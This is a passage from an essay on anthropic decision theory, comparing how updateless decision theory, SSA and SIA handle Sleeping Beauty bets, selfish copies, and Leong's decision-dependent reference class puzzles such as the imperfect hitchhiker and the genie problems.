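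Requiring a shared goal *and* a common ancestor would keep Victor out. If each test gives an equivalence relation, requiring both does too, so no closure would be needed when every agent has one parent. But this would also separate the ten strangers who want to help the same charity, and Twinky from her clone, even though the ancestry rule was meant to keep those two together.

Dropping the first rule seems less harmful. If *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* is right, agents with the same goal may not need to share a reference class to cooperate, as long as they expect each other to pick the same policy. The ancestry rule would then link the two clones, and the altered clone could work with Victor as an ally without involving the other clone. But the ancestry rule would still require two sisters who now want opposite things to act on a single policy, and somebody would have to decide how much that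 policy should favour each of them.

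## Setting how much each linked agent's welfare counts

Even if the two sisters share a policy, the best policy depends on how much each sister's welfare counts. The same is true of perfect clones. In the comments on *Decision Theory with F@#!ed-Up Reference Classes*, the commenter who proposed the two tests imagined an event with probability 1/4 that creates eight extra clones of you. If it doesn't happen, there are no clones. Everyone wakes in an identical room without knowing whether the event happened, and chooses between getting a dollar if it did and getting a dollar if it didn't.

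All the participants are linked, so they all make the same choice. Betting on the event wins nine dollars if it happens, one for each person. Betting against it wins one dollar if it doesn't happen.

| | Bet on the event | Bet against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of everyone's winnings | 1/4 × 9 = $2.25 | 3/4 × 1 = $0.75 |
| Average winnings per person | 1/4 × 1 = $0.25 | 3/4 × 1 = $0.75 |

The linked set is the same in both rows, but the advice is opposite. Weights between those in the two rows are also possible. If each extra clone's dollar counts for a fraction *w* of the original's, betting on the event is worth (1 + 8*w*)/4, and it is the better bet when *w* is above 1/4.

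The weights needn't be equal, either. In the commenter's other example, two linked agents, Alice and Bob, both care ten times as much about Alice's welfare as about Bob's. UDT allows any of these weights. Leong had made a similar point in the post itself, writing that the theory requires a utility function over complete histories of what the programs do but doesn't restrict how that function compares histories with different numbers of people.

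### Two rules for guessing where you are

Someone unfamiliar with UDT would probably first ask how likely the event is, given that they are awake in one of these rooms. Philosophers have two main rules for answering this. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you keep the ordinary probability of each possible world and then reason as if you were a random member of your reference class within that world. This anthropic reference class contains the people you might have turned out to be. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, so worlds with more people in your position become more likely.

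In the Sleeping Beauty problem, SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2 and SIA gives it 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings happen on tails. With the clones, SSA leaves the event's probability at 1/4. SIA weights each outcome by the number of people who wake, nine if the event happens and one if it doesn't, which raises the probability to (1/4 × 9)/(1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

The commenter said that SIA therefore recommends betting on the event and SSA recommends betting against it, although the reference class includes all the participants either way. Leong had thought that the reference class *did* say how to average utilities, at least for someone unsure who they are. He replied that the two rules should agree about all bets, because SIA allows for the number of winners in the probability, while SSA allows for it in the decision theory. Their disagreement is easier to follow with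 all four combinations set out:

| | Counting only your own dollar | Counting every linked person's dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **SSA (event has probability 1/4)** | On: $0.25, against: $0.75 | On: $2.25, against: $0.75 |
| **SIA (event has probability 3/4)** | On: $0.75, against: $0.25 | On: $6.75, against: $0.25 |

Leong compared the top right cell with the bottom left one, which do agree, while the commenter compared the two cells on the left. Leong had thought that SSA and SIA would use different reference classes, but he later conceded that the class includes all the participants under both rules. His point about bets still shows that a probability rule doesn't determine the choice until someone also says whose dollars count.

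Armstrong makes the same observation about decision theories. An evidential agent who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal agent who uses SIA, so nobody could tell from an agent's choices which decision theory or which anthropic assumption it uses. He therefore leaves out anthropic probabilities and uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, the fact that the copies will decide alike, and a description of how much they care about each other.

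### What different Beauties would pay

Armstrong tests this approach on the coupon that pays £1 on tails, for which a Beauty raising money for a cause would pay up to £2/3. A *total utilitarian* Beauty, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, would pay the same, since two people receive the profit on tails. This holds whether she cares about everyone or only her copies, as long as a machine sells the coupon, because a thorough altruist would also care about a human seller's profit. An *average utilitarian* Beauty who cares only about her copies divides their total profit on tails by two, so she pays no more than £1/2.

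Selfish Beauties are harder to classify. Like Twinky and her clone, they describe their goals in the same words but want different things, and it's unclear who "me" refers to when only one of them exists. Armstrong calls the copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White and supposes that either could be the one who exists on heads. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about the person with her own body, so Sleeping Beauty doesn't care about Snow White's losses. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty cares about whoever exists on heads, because that person has a mind exactly like hers, but on tails she cares only about herself.

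The table shows what each outcome is worth to Sleeping Beauty if everyone pays £*x* for the coupon. Armstrong gives the values in the first three rows, and the last two rows follow from them.

| World (and its probability) | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
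| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price worth paying | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Each entry in the physically selfish column is half the corresponding total utilitarian entry, so the two Beauties would pay the same price. Their prices would differ if each also gave some weight to average utility. An equal mixture of total and average utilities gives a price of 60p, while an equal mixture of physically selfish and average utilities gives about 57p.

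An earlier version of Armstrong's theory didn't distinguish two kinds of selfishness, and its selfish agents paid 1/2. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a 2014 post by the LessWrong user Beluga, replied to that version. Beluga imagined two cells, each containing a gnome before the coin toss. A human appears in one cell on heads and in both on tails, and each gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its cell. For each gnome, there are four equally likely combinations of cell and coin. A human appears in the gnome's cell in three of them, two of which are tails, so the gnome should advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. Accepting this doesn't require a special theory of anthropic probability, because the gnome exists however the coin lands.

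The gnome's calculation is right for a human who uses "me" to mean the person in this cell, which matches Armstrong's physically selfish Beauty. But it doesn't show that a selfish person has to think of herself that way. Armstrong thinks selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

The definition of selfishness can change the odds an agent should accept by a factor of a trillion trillion. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, physicists are about to test two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them the test is unnecessary, and offers to bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. Armstrong thinks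 a total utilitarian philosopher should accept these odds, because all the others will make the same bet and the total winnings in the large universe will be a trillion trillion times greater, but that a selfish philosopher should bet only at even odds. According to his own table, even odds are right only for a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish philosopher is much more likely to exist in the large universe, and should bet as the total utilitarian does. Beluga noticed this consequence of the gnome argument and didn't think it was a strong objection.

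Armstrong also asks what happens if some of the philosophers are altruistic and others selfish. He answers that their decisions aren't linked, because they would choose differently even if they all believed in the link. How much the agents care about each other can therefore determine whether they are linked, which makes it harder to treat the weights and the reference class as separate inputs.

### People who never see the coupon

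The average utilitarian in the table averages only over copies of herself. Suppose she also cares about *n* outsiders, who take no part in the experiment. A total profit of 2(1 − *x*) on tails is now spread over 2 + *n* people, and a loss of *x* on heads is spread over 1 + *n*. She breaks even when

> 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) = x/(1 + n), which gives x = (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n)

With no outsiders, the price is £1/2. With eight, it is 18/28, or about 64p. As *n* grows, the price approaches £2/3, the total utilitarian's price, because two extra people hardly change the size of the population, so averaging becomes almost the same as adding. The outsiders affect the price even though none of them buys a coupon, wins anything or shares a decision with Beauty.

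Armstrong describes this as closely analogous to a known puzzle about SSA, whose probabilities depend on who is in the anthropic reference class. In this case, choosing that class has exactly the same effect on the bet as choosing whose welfare to average. If the class contains the Beauties and *n* outsiders, a random member is a Beauty with probability 1/(1 + *n*) on heads and 2/(2 + *n*) on tails. Someone who learns that she is a Beauty should then give tails a probability of (2 + 2*n*)/(4 + 3*n*), which is the same formula as before.

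Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) shows how much freedom this choice allows. Its tenth chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, applies SSA to *observer-moments*, or brief stretches of one person's experience. In one example, a machine tosses a coin. On heads it creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails it creates only the one with the black beard. Everyone created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when they can see their own beard. If all these hours belong to one reference class, the hours in which someone knows they have a black beard make up half of the class on tails but only a quarter on heads. Someone who sees that they have a black beard should then give heads a probability of 1/3. If the people who have just seen their black beard form a class of their own, the probability stays at 1/2.

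Bostrom argues that different observer-moments may use different reference classes, and that the narrower class avoids several paradoxes. The same choice between a wider and a narrower class arises when deciding how much each agent's welfare counts. Suppose that, once the lights are on, a machine offers everyone with a black beard a coupon that pays £1 on heads. A buyer who wants to raise the average wealth of everyone in existence will pay up to £1/3, while a buyer who wants to raise the average wealth only of people with black beards will pay up to £1/2.

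Moving people between anthropic classes doesn't change whose decisions are linked. Under UDT1.1, somebody sitting in the dark and the same person an hour later follow a single policy, even if Bostrom puts them in different classes. Beauty's anthropic class might also include an outsider, such as a medieval farmer, whose decisions have nothing to do with hers.

Averaging can also make an agent bet as if she accepted the Doomsday argument, which says that humans should expect to die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests, because we would be unusually early members of our species if it had a long future. Armstrong's example is an average utilitarian who chooses between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives some danger, and the other pays £1 on an unrelated event with the same probability. She prefers the second, because a pound raises the average more when fewer people ever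 live. If the probability is 1/2 and survival would make the total population ten times as large, the second coupon is worth five and a half times as much to her. She hasn't learnt anything about the danger, and Armstrong calls her choice a quirk of the way she values populations.

### Rewriting altruism as selfishness

Leong hoped to avoid some of these complications by starting with perfectly selfish agents. He thought one could always redescribe an altruist as a selfish agent with a different level of welfare. Suppose Alice's welfare is 1 and Bob's is 2, and both care ten times as much about Alice as about Bob. Each values the outcome at 10 × 1 + 2 = 12, so we can treat both as selfish agents with a welfare of 12.

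This works for a fixed pair of people, but not when the number can vary. Suppose the clones in the 2018 example all care about the sum of everyone's winnings. If they bet on the event and it happens, each of the nine has a rewritten welfare of 9. Averaging these gives 1/4 × 9 = 2.25, which is the right value. Adding them gives 1/4 × 81 = 20.25, which counts every dollar nine times. So we still need to know whether to add or average, which is what we were trying to find out.

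The rewriting also leaves out people's preferences about worlds where they don't exist. A total utilitarian Beauty minds if Snow White loses money on heads, even when Beauty doesn't exist. This can't be part of Beauty's private welfare, because she has none in that world. Replacing the −*x* for that case in the table with 0 changes her expected value to 1 − 5*x*/4, and the most she would pay rises from 67p to 80p. A commenter on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* derived the same price for people who care about everyone's money, but only in worlds where they exist.

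Converting selfishness into weights is harder still. A selfish Alice gives herself a weight of 1 and Bob 0, while a selfish Bob does the reverse. UDT can use either set of weights, but a policy for both agents needs a single set. A common ancestor might have chosen equal weights, but neither Alice nor Bob now wants them.

Dai explains why in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to build a selfish agent. One makes the agent's utility depend on its own perceptions, so that it wants to *feel* pleasure. Another writes a detailed description of that particular agent into its utility function. The third has the agent start by caring about everyone and then, after each observation, stop caring about anybody who hasn't observed the same thing. Only the agent with the built-in description is reflectively consistent. Dai argues that humans can't be agents of that kind from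 birth, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

The perception-based agent has the same problem as Twinky. Before being copied, it would want either copy to give up one unit of pleasure so that the other could have two, but a copy offered that choice will keep its own unit. A commenter suggested that a brain doesn't need to store a description of "me", because "me" can work like a file offset on a computer, which finds the right data as long as it is used on the same machine. This explains how a person can be selfish without such a description, but not what a policy should do after copying, when the same pointer refers to two different people.

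An agent that notices the conflict could freeze its present values and keep favouring whoever it now is. Or it could decide that narrowing its concern was a mistake and rewind its values to an earlier point. If an agent of Dai's third type rewinds to before its first observation, it is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know which option was right. In a comment on *SUDT*, he added that UDT is incompatible with ordinary selfishness, because both copies of a UDT agent will put the same relative weight on copy 1 and copy 2, whereas each copy of a selfish human will favour itself. He took this as a reason to doubt whether UDT handles even counterfactual mugging correctly.

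*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) describes an agent that starts with a prior over different kinds of selfishness, some corresponding to SSA and others to SIA, and learns from experience which kind it has. Suppose somebody goes through a hundred rounds of an experiment that copies them whenever a coin lands tails. If we count everyone at the end equally, as SIA does, most of them will remember tails in about two-thirds of the rounds. If each split instead divides a person's weight equally between the two copies, most of the weight will be on people who remember tails in about half the rounds. An agent that remembers tails in about two-thirds of the rounds will mostly act on its SIA-style concern, and one that remembers tails in about half will mostly act on its SSA-style concern.

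The post presents this result as an advantage because it lets UDT treat anthropic evidence much like ordinary evidence. But both kinds of memory will exist after enough rounds. As the post notes, most of the agent's instances will end up selfish in the SSA way if counted by SSA, and in the SIA way if counted by SIA. Each rule is therefore right about most people by its own count, so the experiment can't show which way of counting is correct.

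### Keeping the update

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues against replacing beliefs about where one is with caring weights. It defends an agent that updates its beliefs by SIA, or by SSA with a broad reference class, and then follows evidential decision theory with the updated probabilities.

A Beauty who uses SIA and cares about both wakings assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and knows that if she buys now, she will buy twice on tails. Her expected gain from buying at price *x* is 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*, so she will pay up to 80p. If she pays 75p, she loses 75p on heads and makes 50p on tails, an average loss of 12.5p per experiment. Critics call this double-counting, because the second waking raises both the probability of tails and the size of the winnings.

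Beauty can also be made to lose for certain, in an example DiGiovanni takes from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. On Sunday, someone offers her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, they offer another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth 1/2 × 17 − 1/2 × 14 = $1.50. She wakes twice on tails, so the second bet would win $12 in total, and when she wakes it seems to be worth 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67. If she takes every bet, she loses $2 either way: 17 − 19 on heads and 12 − 14 on tails.

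DiGiovanni replies that it depends on whether she can commit to a plan on Sunday. If she can, she will take the first bet and commit to refusing the second, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, the second bet is a good one given what she believes when she wakes, whatever she did on Sunday. An evidential agent chooses the best available option, and planning from Sunday's point of view is no longer available. DiGiovanni sees no reason to keep giving weight to the way the coin might have landed, since that world doesn't exist. He accepts that he can't refute someone who takes the opposite view as a basic principle.

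He also thinks the critics have the relationship between beliefs and values backwards. If Beauty should refuse to update because updating leads to bad bets, then how much she updates has to depend on whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory, and on how much she cares about her copies. He can't think of any other subject where people should adjust their beliefs about the world to suit their values. This objection has some force against those who drop the update only to improve their betting, but less against UDT, which treats the weights as values from the start. However, UDT then doesn't specify what Beauty should *believe* when she wakes.

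He also argues that refusing to update can itself lose money. Ten people enter a room and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish person who doesn't update on having a jacket values the bet at 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = $2 and takes it. But before the jackets go on, each person has only a 1/20 chance of winning the $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing the $1, so planning to accept costs 25 cents on average. A selfish person who updates gives tails a probability of 10/11 and refuses the bet.

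A UDT agent also refuses, because its sum includes the cases where somebody else gets the jacket. The example is a problem for people who give up anthropic updating but still choose from their present point of view. It also shows why the update seems natural to a selfish person, who counts only one share of the winnings and so can't double-count.

Part of the dispute between DiGiovanni and the updateless view is about weights after all. *SUDT*'s author commented on that post that an updateless theory can imitate updating by giving the same fixed value to every outcome in which the person deciding doesn't exist. Putting 0 in the table for Snow White's world did this and gave a price of 80p, which is what DiGiovanni's Beauty would pay. The author did not adopt such values, for two reasons. First, when they imagined not being real but still being able to affect the real world, they found they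 would still care what happened there. Second, when a choice affects whether the person exists, the fixed value starts to influence the decision, although nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that value.

Dai raised a different worry in the comments on DiGiovanni's post. Agents who can foresee these conflicts but can't work out the best policy in advance have a reason to make themselves updateless and stop favouring their own copies. Most agents in the universe may eventually descend from ones that did so, and it would be strange if almost nobody used the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange, because those agents would be following commitments their predecessors had made, and he has no such predecessors.

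Dai then asked DiGiovanni to imagine resolving today that, if he ever became convinced of updatelessness, he would go back to his beliefs as of 2024. He might then reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and that only a historical accident had stopped him. Dai saw nothing to stop him from going back to his beliefs at fifteen instead. DiGiovanni answered that a hypothetical earlier self who had to choose a plan before knowing who he was might call his present choices a mistake, but that he doesn't now have that perspective.

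## When the choice itself changes who is in the set

In the examples so far, the number of people in identical rooms depended on a coin toss or some other event outside their control. Leong's 2018 post is mainly about problems where it depends on what those people choose. The agents in such a problem have a *decision-dependent* reference class, one whose members change with the option chosen. (Leong's own term is "decision-inconsistent".)

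Leong's reference class contains everyone who might be you, given what you have observed. This is close to Dai's original criterion, that agents run the same program on the same input. If your choice affects who ends up in a certain room, it also affects who could be in that room making the choice, so it can change who is in the class.

The standard puzzles of this kind involve genies and near-perfect predictors, but Leong thinks the problem is almost unavoidable. Small actions have large and unpredictable effects given enough time, and somebody in the future may simulate people from the past. Keeping a diary, for example, makes you easier to simulate accurately, so deciding whether to start one could affect how many people are making that decision in exactly your position.

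### A driver who sometimes stops for anyone

Parfit's hitchhiker is fairly easy with a perfect driver, because people who would refuse to pay never reach town. In Leong's version, the driver still recognises everyone who will pay, but 1% of the time he picks up a traveller whether or not they will pay. A week after arriving, travellers find out whether he would have picked them up even if they were going to refuse.

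Suppose there are 100 travellers, numbered 1 to 100. Rescue is worth 1,000,000 to each of them, death is worth 0, and the driver's fee is 50. The driver picks up number 100 regardless, and the others only if they will pay. None of them knows their number, and they all decide alike.

| | Average over all 100 travellers | Average over those who reach town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pay** | 999,950 | 999,950 |
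| **Refuse** | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If they would all refuse, 99 of them die and number 100 keeps the full 1,000,000. So paying is better by 989,950 when we average over everyone, but refusing is better by 50 when we average over those who reach town.

Paying may also seem right just because it's fair, since the driver saved the traveller's life and $50 is a small price. To remove this reason, Leong imagines that the driver rescues the traveller's whole family and then demands the execution of a random half of them. For a family of six, complying saves three people. Refusing saves all six if the driver was going to stop anyway and nobody otherwise, an average of 0.06 people. The decision has the same structure, but a traveller in town with the whole family alive has a much stronger motive to look for a reason to refuse.

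Travellers approve of their choice whether they pay or refuse, so asking them whether they are happy with it doesn't settle the matter. One who has just refused knows that they are number 100, because no other refuser gets this far, so paying would have cost them 50 for nothing. One who has just paid has only a 1% chance of being number 100, so refusing would almost certainly have killed them. If number 100 has paid, their approval may last only until they learn a week later that the payment was unnecessary.

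Written as a world program, the problem looks like this:

```
def average_result():
    total = 0
    for n in range(1, 101):
        picked_up = (n == 100) or (S("in town") == "pay")
        if not picked_up:
            total += 0
        elif S("in town") == "pay":
            total += 999950
        else:
            total += 1000000
    return total / 100
```

The program calls S for travellers 1 to 99 even if they die in the desert, because the driver's prediction depends on what they would do in town. All 100 travellers are therefore linked whatever S returns, by the criteria for finding instances of the agent. The output of S changes only who is physically in town, so the question is whether the travellers who are not there should count.

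A defender of UDT, arguing with Leong in a comment thread, was surprised that anyone would leave them out. The commenter said that an updateless agent cares about all the copies of itself that might have existed, including those that don't observe what it observes. There is also exactly one traveller to care about in each possible world, so adding up welfare gives the same result as averaging it.

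Refusing leaves number 100 better off by 50 and each of the other 99 travellers worse off by 999,950. If each of the others counts *w* times as much as number 100, refusing is better only when *w* is below 50/(99 × 999,950), or about one in two million. A traveller who refuses must therefore give almost no weight to the worlds where they would have died. In the version with the family of six, the threshold is 1/99.

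Leong was prepared to consider that. He had recently started to doubt whether an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging either, for much the same reason as DiGiovanni, namely that the coin didn't land the other way. He also asked why an agent should care about this counterfactual and not others, such as a world where Omega rewards only people who would refuse to pay.

In UDT, the prior settles the last question. If the agent thought an Omega that rewards refusers was as likely as the usual one, and the stakes were the same, the two rewards would cancel out and the agent should keep its $100. In the problem as stated, it has no reason to think so. But the prior only determines how unrealised worlds compare with each other, and doesn't give someone who ignores them all a reason to take them into account.

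### Two genies

In Leong's *Evil Genie*, a genie offers someone a choice between a million dollars and being pelted with rotten eggs. If the genie predicts that they will take the money, it creates many clones of them, who receive what seems to be the same offer. The clones inevitably also ask for the money, and the genie tortures them.

In this case people regret whatever they choose. Someone who asks for the money realises at once that they are almost certainly a clone, since with 999 clones they have one chance in a thousand of being the original. Someone who asks for the eggs knows that they are the original, since the genie hasn't created any clones, and that they could have had a million dollars.

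Choices like this can arise without copying anybody. Suppose you are hiding from a person who can predict where you will go. Wherever you hide, you will wish you had gone somewhere else. The philosopher Andy Egan's proposed counterexamples to causal decision theory are cases in which agents must make choices they know they will regret. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that the theory gets these cases right. He thinks Egan misapplied it by making the agents commit before they had taken in all the available information about what their acts would cause.

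More deliberation may not help with the genie. When you notice that you are about to hide in the cellar, you learn something about where your pursuer is likely to look. Noticing that you are about to ask the genie for the money is also informative, since it means that many people are probably having the same thought and that you are probably one of those the genie is about to torture. But you still need to know how much the original's million should count against the clones' suffering.

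Leong's *Dilution Genie* doesn't hurt anyone. It offers a choice between $1,000,001 and $10. If it predicts that you will take the larger amount, it creates 999,999 clones who face what looks like the same choice, make it in the same way, and get $1 each. The average for taking the larger amount is then

> (1,000,001 + 999,999 × 1) / 1,000,000 = $2

This is less than $10, so by this measure the smaller offer is better. But a person who takes the $10 can be sure they are the original and have just turned down a million dollars.

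### Three ways to take an average

Leong considers three rules for scoring options when the set of people in your position can change. The simplest, which he calls *individual averages*, scores each option by the average result for everyone who would be in your position if you chose it. For the hitchhiker, these averages are in the right-hand column of the table, so the rule recommends refusing. It also recommends the eggs from the Evil Genie and the $10 from the Dilution Genie.

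Strangely, this rule can count someone towards the score of one option but not another, even if they exist either way. The first 99 travellers count towards the score for paying but not the score for refusing, so their deaths don't lower the score for refusing.

The set can also be empty, which is a more serious problem. With a perfect driver, nobody who would refuse is in town, so the score for refusing is an average of no numbers. Scoring refusal as 0 makes the advice depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. On the scale above, paying scores 999,950, so the traveller pays. But if the traveller puts the zero at being safe in town with their money, paying scores −50 and refusing scores 0, so they refuse and die in the desert.

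Another possible repair is to exclude any option that leaves the set empty. This works for the hitchhiker but fails against a blackmailer who predicts people perfectly and writes only to those who will pay. Nobody who would refuse gets a letter, so the rule excludes refusing. That leaves paying, so the blackmailer writes. Refusing to pay empties the set in both problems, but the hitchhiker then dies, while the blackmailer's target is left alone.

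Leong's next rule, *pairwise averages*, compares two options at a time. It averages over everybody who would be in your position under at least one of them, and counts a person as 0 under any option where they don't exist. All 100 travellers count under both options, so paying averages 999,950 and not paying averages 10,000. In the Dilution Genie problem, an average of $2 beats an average of a thousandth of a cent, which is $10 spread over a million people.

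His last rule, *overall averages*, averages over everybody who would be in your position under at least one of *all* the available options. With only two options, this is the same as comparing them pairwise.

| Problem | Individual averages | Pairwise or overall averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hitchhiker, 1% picked up regardless | Refuse | Pay |
| Hitchhiker, perfect driver | Undefined | Pay |
| Evil Genie | Eggs | Eggs |
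| Dilution Genie | $10 | $1,000,001 |
| Perfect blackmailer | Undefined | Refuse |

### Going round in a circle

The right-hand column looks better in this table, where every problem has only two options. With three options, pairwise averages can fail to produce a ranking. Leong showed this with seven clones, but three clones are enough.

A perfect predictor works out which option the clones would choose if they woke up in town. It then wakes one of them in town and the other two on a plain. None of them knows their number. Everyone's payoff depends on the predicted option, wherever they wake.

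| | Wakes in town if the option is | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Payoff from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Clone 1** | A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Clone 2** | B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Clone 3** | C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

To compare A with B, we count clones 1 and 2, who get a total of 1 from A and 3 from B. To compare B with C, we count clones 2 and 3, who get 1 from B and 3 from C. So B beats A and C beats B. But when we compare A with C, we count clones 1 and 3, who get 3 from A and 1 from C, so A beats C.

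An agent using this rule could choose any of the three options, depending on which two it compares first. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B.

Every option has a total of 3 over all three clones. The apparent advantages come entirely from leaving one clone out of each comparison. For instance, clone 3 would lose 2 in the move from A to B, but isn't counted because neither option puts them in town.

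### The button nobody would press

Overall averages avoid the cycle because the same people count towards every option's score. Their drawback is that an option can add people to the calculation even if nobody would choose it.

In Leong's *Catastrophe Button* scenario, clones 1 and 2 are the only people who could be in town if the options are A and B. Option C is to press a button that leads to an unimaginably bad outcome. Clone 3 wakes in town only if the predictor expects somebody to press it. These payoffs reproduce Leong's averages:

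| | Clones 1 and 2 together | Clone 3 | Average without the button | Average with the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **B** | 8 | −1,007 | 4 | −333 |

Without the button, B beats A by 4 to 3. With the button, clone 3 also counts, and A beats B by 2 to −333. Nobody will press the button, so clone 3 will never wake in town. Leong finds it absurd that adding the button still reverses the choice between A and B.

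The principle at stake, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding an option shouldn't change how you rank the ones you already had. Some philosophers doubt that breaking it is always a mistake, since ordinary judgements seem to break it. A polite guest might take a small slice of cake rather than the last large one, but take the large one if an even larger slice is added, because taking it then looks less greedy. The button doesn't change A or B in this way, because their effects on all three clones are the same with or without it.

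The absurd reversal happens only because, under the rule, whether clone 3 matters depends on which options are available. Clone 3 loses 1,007 under B even if there is no button. An agent that cares about clone 3 as much as the others should therefore choose A in both cases, and one that doesn't care about clone 3 at all should choose B in both.

### Why not just care about all the clones?

If the three people really are clones, it seems natural to count them all from the start. Leong replied that his examples work just as well with *semi-clones*, agents who decide a narrow range of problems exactly as you do but are otherwise different people. A semi-clone might have grown up in a different country and have a different personality and taste in ice cream, but will still make the same choice as you when the genie appears, because the part of their mind that handles these decisions is the same.

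A selfish person has little reason to care about semi-clones. To make this more convincing, Leong suggests imagining that yours have banded together to murder your family. Even so, as long as nobody in town can tell which person they are, you could be any of the semi-clones there. He concludes that selfish agents in this position should care only about the people in town, so the choice again changes who is in the set.

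A decision problem can also contain agents that nobody intends to count. Leong asked why one of the participants couldn't be an ape if the utility function covers only humans. The ape could be linked to the others, in that it would press the same button, without its welfare adding to the score.

The commenter who had proposed the two tests for linking replied that the problems in these examples begin only when the reference class depends on observations, "so don't do that". In the commenter's view, what an agent sees in a toy problem shouldn't change whom it cares about. It should fix the weights before it looks, use them to score each complete policy, and follow the best policy even after learning that it is the agent in town.

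This removes both failures that appear with three options. Every policy gets a single number, so the ranking can't form a cycle. If the three clones above have equal weights, A, B and C tie at 3. If clone 1 counts double, A scores 4, B scores 5 and C scores 3, so B is best no matter where the comparison starts. An extra option can't reverse the order either, because it adds a new number without changing the others.

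### A hundred rooms

Leong tested this reply on a larger example. There are 100 clones in separate rooms, and only the choice of the person in room 1 has any effect. Omega predicts that choice. If the prediction is A or B, only room 1 is red. If it is C, all the rooms are red. You find yourself in a red room.

| Choice in a red room | Person in room 1 | Each of the other 99 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
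| **A** | 100 | −10 | −890 |
| **B** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **C** | −1,000 | −1,000 | −100,000 |

Leong argued that if only A and B are available, you can infer from being in a red room that you are in room 1. A selfish person should then take A and get 100 instead of 50. But if C is also available, anyone could be in a red room under some option, so the set also includes the other 99 people, and B looks better. The problem has the same structure as the Catastrophe Button, but with more people.

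A policy in this game gives one choice for a red room and one for a room of any other colour. There are nine policies if C is available and four if it isn't. The choice for other colours has no effect, because only the person in room 1 matters and their room is always red. So the nine policies have three totals, −890, 50 and −100,000. With equal weights, the best policies choose B in a red room. Removing C removes the worst total and doesn't affect the other two.

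The person in room 1 who follows this advice may know exactly who they are, yet they give up 50 to spare 99 other people a loss of 10 each. The defender of UDT in that discussion accepted that the choice was "self-sacrificing" from that person's point of view. Before the experiment, anyone who cared equally about all the clones would have wanted the person in room 1 to make that choice.

Semi-clones may deserve less than equal weight. If each of the other 99 people gets a fraction *w* of the weight given to the person in room 1, A is worth 100 − 990*w* and B is worth 50. A is better than B when *w* is below 5/99, or about 5%. C is always the worst, so its availability still doesn't matter.

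The same approach answers the Evil Genie problem. Suppose the genie makes 999 clones, the torture is as bad for each as losing $10 million, and the eggs are as bad as losing $1,000. Taking the money is better if each clone's suffering counts for less than about one ten-thousandth of the original's. Otherwise the eggs are better. In either case, the person who chooses may later wish they had chosen differently, but the score doesn't include that regret.

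### What stays fixed

Leong then made the example harder by letting option C overwrite people's memories. The other 99 people are only semi-clones under A and B. If Omega predicts C, it replaces their memories with yours, which turns them into perfect clones. If you care only about perfect clones, you count just yourself under A or B, but 100 people under C.

The defender replied that this was equivalent to choosing between getting 100, getting 50, and creating many clones who each get −1,000. If you don't otherwise mind how many clones exist, you should obviously take A. Leong pointed out that some people who exist under two options would then count under one and not the other. He had found the same feature counterintuitive in individual averages.

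UDT holds fixed the function that assigns a value to each complete history. That function can count perfect clones and nobody else, so it can give the same person a weight of 1 in one history and 0 in another. But the value it assigns to a given history can't change because somebody added an option or noticed the colour of a wall.

Even individual averages can pass this test in some problems. If 100 travellers exist in the same history, UDT allows a utility function that averages only over those who reach town. This function gives 1,000,000 for refusing and 999,950 for paying, so a UDT agent using it would refuse. Leong noticed this but considered it an abuse of the theory, because UDT uses one utility function to choose a whole policy, including what to do in the desert. Suppose the travellers must also decide whether to light a fire that would keep people alive for another night if nobody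 picks them up. A function that counts only the people in town would assign no value to lighting the fire.

With a single traveller, the function must assign some value to the history where they die. If that value is 0, they should pay. Refusing is better only if dying in the desert is less than about 51 worse than a free ride to town. Very few people have values like that, so the imperfect hitchhiker is a fairly easy problem for anyone willing to choose a policy from the desert.

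### Ten selfish sleepers

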